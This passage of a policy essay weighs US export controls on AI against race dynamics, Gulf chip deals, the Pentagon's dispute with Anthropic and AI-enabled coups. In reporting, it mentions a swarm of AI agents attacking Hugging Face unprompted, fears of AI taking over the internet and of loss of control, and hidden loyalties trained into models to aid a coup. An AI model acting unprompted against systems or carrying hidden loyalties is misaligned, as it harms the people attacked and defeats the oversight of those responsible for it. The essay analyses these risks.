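Customers who switch from Claude to a Chinese model because Washington might withdraw access may face a similar risk from Beijing. In July 2026 Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), industry participants warned that limits would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad, the same argument American companies make to Washington.

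On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of certain models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or social stability. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the restriction would cover such models if they had at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or ranked among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the same number BIS chose in January 2025.

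The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and would make licensing easier for other open-source exports. It was still a draft on 20 November, although exporters already had to register exports of the listed technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced Technologies* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the flow of models but has not yet done so. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

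The ministry says that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, so the draft would restrict weights but not hosted access, whereas the June letter took hosted access away. If the bank in Jakarta has already downloaded a Qwen model, neither government can switch that copy off, but the bank would depend on Alibaba to publish the next version and possibly on Beijing to permit it. Having the file on its own machines protects the bank, and an American open-weight model would protect it equally well.

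### Controls that leave allies alone

Supporters of controls can also reply that Washington doesn't have to restrict the bank in Jakarta. Much of the anger in June came from the letter's breadth. Macron would have had much less to complain about if the letter had named Chinese military bodies and their contractors, or had named Chinese-owned companies, as Anthropic's terms do.

It would also have spared Anthropic's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Many of them must be citizens or permanent residents by now, though, and the letter didn't affect those groups.

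Allies would want assurance that a narrow rule will stay narrow. The government could promise them notice and a hearing before cutting them off, but a later president could break the promise. Exempting only some allies also causes trouble, as when the Diffusion Rule favoured some NATO members over others.

Chip controls aimed at China also affect the countries where Chinese companies rent or buy hardware. The November rule covers Indonesia, and Engadget cites a report that Nvidia has blocked shipments of AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. A bank in Jakarta may therefore end up paying more for local computing power.

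A hosted model is easier to restrict narrowly, because the provider can refuse Chinese-owned customers and keep serving everyone else from the same data centre. A bank would have to show who owns it, and perhaps do so again each year, which is tedious but gives it little reason to switch to a Chinese model such as Qwen.

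## The objection that treating AI as a race raises the danger for everyone

Narrower rules might keep the bank in Jakarta as a customer, but they would still target China, and some critics worry most about how China will react. They think calling AI a race, and restricting chips and models to win it, helps create the race.

Suppose the US government cuts off China's supply of chips and says that whoever gets strong AI first will dominate everyone else. Chinese officials can reasonably take that as a threat, so they spend more on their own chips and models. US officials then cite the spending as proof that China is racing. Both governments press their developers to hurry, and the developers cut back on testing.

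Winning such a race may not protect anybody. No developer knows how to guarantee control over a system far more capable than its makers. A winner that builds one before solving this problem may lose control of it, which would harm people in both countries. Supporters of export controls hope a wide lead will leave time to solve the problem first, but these critics doubt it.

### Racing to the Precipice

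In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry as a simple game. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

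A team gets 1 point for its own success and 0 for a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese team has 0.5, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. The American team would like a safety level of 0.7, which would give it a score of 0.2. But the Chinese team could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.3. It would take that risk, because it would have almost a 30 per cent chance of success and gets nothing if the Americans win. To deter it, the American team has to lower its own safety level to 0.4. The Chinese team could then tie only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The Americans therefore win, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

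If enmity is only 0.5, the American team can choose a safety level of 0.8. The Chinese team could still overtake it by dropping its own safety level to 0.4, which would be worth 0.4 points on average. But letting the Americans win is worth just as much, because the Chinese team has an 80 per cent chance of getting half a point from an American success. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

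When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A wider gap therefore lets the leader be more careful, as supporters of export controls say, while greater enmity makes it less careful, as opponents say. Controls make this race safer only if they widen the gap by a larger factor than they increase enmity. If they doubled the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

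Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when each team's capability is a random number. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

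Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and extra teams usually increase it. The risk also falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two bitter rivals who knew each other's strength would face a 42 per cent chance of disaster instead of 67 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that a race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to improve its chances, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Publishing estimates of how far China is behind might therefore do some harm when the gap is small. But they acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

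The percentages are not forecasts. In the game, capabilities are fixed before the race begins, so nobody can restrict chips, steal weights or distill a rival's model. The teams can't sabotage each other or sign a treaty, and no small accidents scare them into being more careful. The game also assumes that enmity is equal on both sides, and nobody has a way to measure enmity between governments. The game is still useful for working out which effects of a policy to compare.

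### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a race might say that a country must not lose a contest for world power, however dangerous the contest is. Their case for racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at almost every intellectual task, assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

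The first danger is war, started by the kind of pre-emptive attack that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also feared. Espionage makes this worse for the leader. If China can steal American research, the lead shrinks, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no race to win.
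- The United States hides how close it is, which is hard to do with enormous data centres.
- China believes it may well win, so the race is too close to leave time for safety.

By this reasoning, a wide American lead would give China the strongest motive to attack. The risk would be greatest where the two countries already have a dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

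The second danger is losing control of the AI. To be decisive, the winner's AI would have to surpass every other country's armed forces and AI systems before anyone could catch up or intervene, so its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast. Control methods that worked on last month's system might fail on this month's, with hardly any time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman say the assumption behind the race makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful, but they don't estimate how likely it is. The third danger is that whoever controlled the winning system could overpower the institutions of their own country.

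They conclude that both countries would be better off if neither raced, and they illustrate this by assigning points to each outcome. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, because 10 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each country would race whatever it expected the other to do.

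With these points, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That is why Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could work. But the result depends heavily on winning alone being worth only 2 points. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

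Their paper also includes a less hopeful example, in which an American government is 90 per cent sure it can control a superintelligence and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one, since a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman would answer that this leaves out war and the threat to American democracy. The two countries face a trust dilemma only if their leaders take those dangers seriously. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he doesn't take them seriously.

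Inspections also pose a practical problem. Katzke and Futerman admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems and inspectors would learn too much. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to pick out, since it would need the largest data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. But companies now train their most advanced commercial models in the largest data centres. An inspector would have to tell an ordinary product from a forbidden one, probably by looking at the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect.

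This argument doesn't rule out all export controls. Katzke and Futerman say a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their reasoning would allow a rule that keeps a good hacking tool from the Chinese army, but it counts against controls whose stated purpose is to make the United States dominant.

### The Most Dangerous Fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 collection, Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the evidence from China doesn't support the American account of a two-sided race to superintelligence, and that acting on this account could make it true. If he is right, each appeal to the race makes regulation and cooperation look naive and gives Beijing another reason to start racing.

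Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence thought the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false alarm was at most part of the cause of the Soviet buildup, because the Soviets had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

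American talk of a race can't explain all of China's effort in AI either. In 2017, five years before Washington restricted chip exports, Beijing announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls did not create that ambition, though they may have made China spend faster or rely less on foreign suppliers.

### What Beijing requires and what it says

China makes its AI developers wait for approval, so it probably isn't willing to give up everything for speed. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, whereas the American pre-release review is voluntary. The regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard from that year, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden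 questions.

But many of the forbidden questions are political, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. The filing rules also cover only services offered to the public. A laboratory could build a much stronger model for its own use without filing anything.

China's national standards body and its Cyberspace Administration say that AI needs monitoring because it may escape human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The US and Chinese governments could discuss this shared concern, though it doesn't show how much Beijing would slow its AI development.

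Beijing presents the American controls as an attempt to hold China back. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on rented compute, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, took the same view of Amodei's call in September for slower progress. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and described the call as a coordinated effort by American companies to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited.

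State newspapers publish what suits the government, so they are weak evidence of what officials privately believe. But they show that China's official media treat American restrictions as hostile, as the objection predicts. These outlets are suspicious even of an American proposal to slow down when it comes from someone who also wants the restrictions.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could be valuable if an AI system attacked Chinese networks and nobody knew whether the American government had ordered it. It also requires little of either side, because neither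 has to delay a model or admit an inspector.

On 16 November the United States announced its new rule on rented compute. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Global Times, another state newspaper, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned AI chips. It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place.

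This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that controls make cooperation impossible. Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport two days after the new rule, though he had other reasons to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further export controls. If she is right, the pressure helped bring China to the meeting, which supporters of controls could fairly count in their favour. So far the meeting has produced a channel for communication and a promise to cooperate, but no limits on what either country builds.

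### Whether a lead brings agreement

Supporters reply that a lead makes a serious agreement more likely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises extending the American lead to gain more leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. A country that is far behind has more to gain from limits on the leader.

Trump has reacted to leading in the opposite way. Asked about cooperation after the September summit, he said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Another president might use the lead differently. But the reply works only if a leader is willing to give up some of the advantage, and Trump sees having the lead as a reason not to.

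The country that is behind may not want to sign either, because an agreement could keep it behind permanently. In 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. Formal talks on strategic arms began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, and produced the first limits in 1972. According to Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Amodei mentions these talks in his September essay. They are a good precedent for rivals agreeing on limits, but they give little support to the idea that a wide lead helps.

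The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits the supporters' view better. The United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later it agreed to scrap all its missiles of that class if the Americans did the same. American pressure helped, but it did so by countering missiles the Soviets had already deployed, so the two sides were again closer to equal when they signed.

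Washington could also bargain with the controls by offering to sell China more chips if it accepted inspections. Those chips would help China catch up, but refusing to trade them would leave Washington with less to offer. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments start by using their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. They could do this without giving up any controls or deciding who is ahead.

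### Slowing down and keeping the controls

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tries to combine a slowdown with continued pressure on China. His first reason for slowing down is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. His second is the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

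He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what others do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

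Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two to make models safer before they reach critical levels of ability, but he doesn't want to stop training them. The third step goes further than his position earlier in 2026, when he saw no way to enforce a general slowdown. But he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wants to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft and curb distillation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

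This combination makes sense for the first two steps, which don't need China's consent. Agreement among American companies would relieve the pressure they put on one another, and if controls slow Chinese developers at the same time, American ones can wait without losing their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese developers learn a lot by following closely behind American ones. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

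Anthropic would benefit from the plan as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A market leader may gain from rules that slow its competitors, though Anthropic has accepted the first step without waiting for them. Leavy (2026) argues from the other side that *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This worry would be fair if American developers stopped while Chinese ones continued at full speed, but Amodei's plan would keep controls in place to prevent that.

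The third step is much harder to combine with controls. Amodei has to persuade China to accept limits on AI while calling it authoritarian and a "grave danger". Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, doubts that a government described this way will negotiate, and suggests starting with what both countries stand to lose. Tone may matter less than he thinks, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while denouncing each other. The harder problem is that Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States stays ahead and decides which chips China may buy.

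Export controls may also make a slowdown harder to verify. Inspectors could estimate how much training a country does by counting its advanced chips, which is easier when the chips come from a few known makers. Controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, whose output would be much harder for outsiders to count. Inspections would also expose some American secrets to China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop countries from building superintelligence before it is safe, and accepts both the risk to those secrets and the loss of the American lead.

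Amodei doesn't accept losing the lead, which could conflict with his aim of making AI safe if fixing a model took longer than the lead allowed. Suppose evaluators find a serious fault in a new American model that its developer needs ten months to fix. ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind. If Chinese developers kept going, the American developer would have to either finish the repair and perhaps let China pass, or release the model with the fault. Amodei has said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement covers a fault that the developer can fix, but only too late to stay ahead.

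## The objection that the controls do not separate democratic from authoritarian power

Critics conclude that the controls separate America's friends from its rivals, whatever their form of government, although supporters usually describe them as a way to keep the strongest AI in democratic hands. The United States sells advanced AI chips to Gulf monarchies and has punished an American developer for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance. In June 2026 it also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using models that some of them had helped to build.

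### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

The American organisation Freedom House gives the United Arab Emirates 18 out of 100 for political freedom (The Intercept, *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, 2026), yet the country has broader access to American AI chips than any other Gulf state (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

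The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia reached a similar agreement with the United States six months later. That November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company could buy more computing power than the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed an entire middle-tier country.

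In July 2026 BIS went further for the Emirates with the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which puts the country in Group A:5 with America's closest export-control partners. Every Emirati government agency, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud division, Core42, can do so until 6 April 2027, after which they must apply to keep this access unless they have become American companies. The rule doesn't specify what becoming American would involve, and the export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition. Humain has only a licence, which BIS can revoke.

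G42 also plans to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres, on a campus that would eventually reach five gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi Campus Is Planned* (2026). Its American partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

The Emirates get models as well as chips. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) adds that Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed agreements with OpenAI on using AI in public administration. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. Such records can't show how much anyone used it or for what purpose.

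### What the conditions cover

The November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without specifying them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the deals but calls for the government to publish the requirements. The July rule keeps the general restrictions on dangerous users and uses. It also does not extend the Emirati government's approval to state-owned companies or contractors, and cites a BIS officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling.

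These safeguards mainly protect against diversion to places such as China and Iran. The July rule sets no conditions on how the Emirati government treats its own people. It also allows a licence exception for some items in BIS's "crime control" category, which exists largely to keep police equipment from governments that abuse human rights.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok, which a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab later linked to G42. Anyone who objects to supplying a Chinese police bureau has the same reason to object to supplying an Emirati one. The objection to supplying the Emirati bureau is stronger in one respect, because BIS has approved every Emirati agency in advance.

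Defenders of the deals argue that a partner with American chips will accept American conditions, while a partner without them will turn to China. G42's divestment from Huawei is some evidence for the first claim. The Middle East Institute adds that the United States needs partners abroad to build more total compute than China.

The threat to turn to China is more credible for models than for chips, because the Emirates have already built a model on Qwen. No other supplier yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and Chinese companies are themselves renting American chips abroad, so Washington could probably have asked for more.

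The Emirates also have ways to resist conditions. They have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, they host American forces, and MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats said they would investigate whether the deal had influenced the chip approvals. The purchase gives the president's family a financial tie to a government on which he is supposed to enforce conditions, though it doesn't prove that the deal influenced the approvals.

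### Anthropic's Gulf investors

Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes a 2025 memo, leaked to Wired, in which Amodei explained the change to staff. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money. He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

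The Intercept adds that Amodei expected the investment to give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. He dismissed the likely charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache". MGX later invested in Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026.

Gulf investors each held less than 5 per cent of Anthropic when it filed to go public in October, and a shareholder that small doesn't receive weights or chips. Amodei can therefore take their money and still consistently oppose giving authoritarian governments control of AI. Taking it is harder to reconcile with his public warning that dictators could use strong AI to make their rule permanent, because that warning applies to Abu Dhabi as much as to Beijing.

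### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The case for keeping AI in democratic hands also assumes that democracies will use it acceptably. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon was already using Claude extensively, for example to analyse intelligence. He refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

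The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this a "simple, commonsense request" and said that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide how the military used Claude.

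The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* defends the Pentagon's position on the reasonable ground that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says its two exceptions concern broad kinds of use.

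"Lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, though. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people, and Congress has not decided whether to allow that.

Trump and Hegseth retaliated on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the designation an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly.

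On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority required only a reasonable concern about reliability, not hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted the concern because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

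Seventeen former national security officials who supported Anthropic's request warn in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that the ruling lets any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor". Export controls add to this problem because a government that can stop a developer from serving foreign customers can also threaten to do so when the developer refuses a request at home.

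### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers a worse form of misuse, in which people use AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Strong AI could remove the need for such cooperation, just as it could free a dictator from depending on his police.

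The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the successors it helped build and eventually to military systems. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

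They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. They also want strong security, since a plotter could steal a model or tamper with it. Their argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace most of the people a coup now needs, which today's models can't do.

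The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and limited releases are already concentrating power in a few companies and government agencies. This seems too broad, because refusing Claude to the laboratory in Hefei doesn't deprive an American court or newspaper of anything. To prevent a coup, the people who could resist it need models about as good as the plotters', and they can have such models whether or not China does.

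The risk is greater when a control aimed abroad also limits access at home. The June letter did this, and the voluntary pre-release review can too, because it lets officials help choose who gets a new model first. If a future president gave powerful AI to his security agencies but kept it from congressional investigators and his opponents, he would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

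For now, any such advantage would probably be brief. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. But controls that created a lead of several years would also leave foreign governments less able to resist anyone who seized power in Washington.

### Rules by passport

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the June letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the employees who had built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

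Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a finding by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. The letter exempted those who had become citizens or permanent residents, but a Canadian choosing between jobs in Toronto and San Francisco now has to consider that a letter could end her access to her own work overnight.

An employee's nationality is relevant to security risk. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services, and Beijing can put pressure on relatives at home. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen working at Google, with stealing AI secrets. But two of Moscow's most damaging spies, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, were American citizens with security clearances. Checking individuals and recording who opens sensitive files would also cover people like them.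 A rule for all foreigners is even cruder than one based on specific nationalities, because it treats a Canadian and a Chinese citizen alike.

Excluding a researcher can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist ties, took away his security clearance and kept him in the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case was unusual, but a few exceptional people can matter a great deal in AI research too.

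### Whether democracies correct their mistakes

Supporters can accept these criticisms and still prefer an American lead, because courts, elections and a free press make misuse easier to correct in a democracy. The Pentagon dispute gives this argument some support, because Anthropic was able to refuse its own government, explain why in public, sue, and win one of its two cases. A Chinese developer that did the same to the People's Liberation Army could expect much harsher punishment than losing its contracts.

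But correction can be slow. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. The public got proof only in 2013, after Edward Snowden left the country and illegally leaked a secret court order. The eventual correction depended on that leak. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended the bulk collection.

The supporters' answer holds only if someone can discover the misuse and report it, which is hard when the work is classified. It also requires judges to examine the government's national security claims. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April 2026 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". In September the court interpreted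 ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

Democratic correction works only if officials obey the courts and voters can still remove them. This is a fair assumption about misuse of today's models, because such misuse leaves most institutions intact. It is much less safe for strong AI, since a president with an obedient AI workforce might be able to ignore a court or an election. Supporters therefore rely on democratic correction most heavily in the case of strong AI, where it is least certain to work.

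Elections also do little to protect people who can't vote in them. Amodei's exception covers mass surveillance of Americans, but he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. If an American agency reads a German's messages, she can't vote in American elections, though her own government can object.

### Redrawing the line

An inconsistent rule can be made consistent by tightening it as well as by loosening it. If American chips help the Emirates spy on dissidents, the United States could restrict chip sales to the Emirates. Selling more chips to China would not help those dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, takes roughly this view in The Intercept. He thinks Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic suggests that the company's anti-authoritarian arguments are cynical, but he generally agrees with restricting chip sales to China. He also attributes the company's language to a wish to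 avoid regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for mandatory testing.

Congress could ban AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans without changing any export rule. Someone who distrusts every government might still want several countries to have strong AI so that they can restrain one another. That would be a reason to let China catch up, but doing so would not protect people whose own government used AI against them.

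The United States could also say openly that it is restricting a military rival. The Gulf deals would then fit its policy, provided the chips stayed out of Chinese hands, but supporters of the controls could no longer rely mainly on the argument against dictatorship. To keep that argument, they would need conditions on how partners use the technology. BIS could start in April 2027 by making G42's access depend on inspections and a ban on using the chips to track dissidents. However, inspectors would struggle to see what a state-backed company runs for its own government, and Abu Dhabi might refuse the inspections.

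## Whether access to a model can be withheld

Whichever countries the United States forbids, someone has to keep the models out of them. The laboratory in Hefei can try to open an account, steal the weights, train its own model on another model's answers, or download an open-weight model. Developers can try to prevent the first three, with very different chances of success, but can do almost nothing about the last.

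### Accounts

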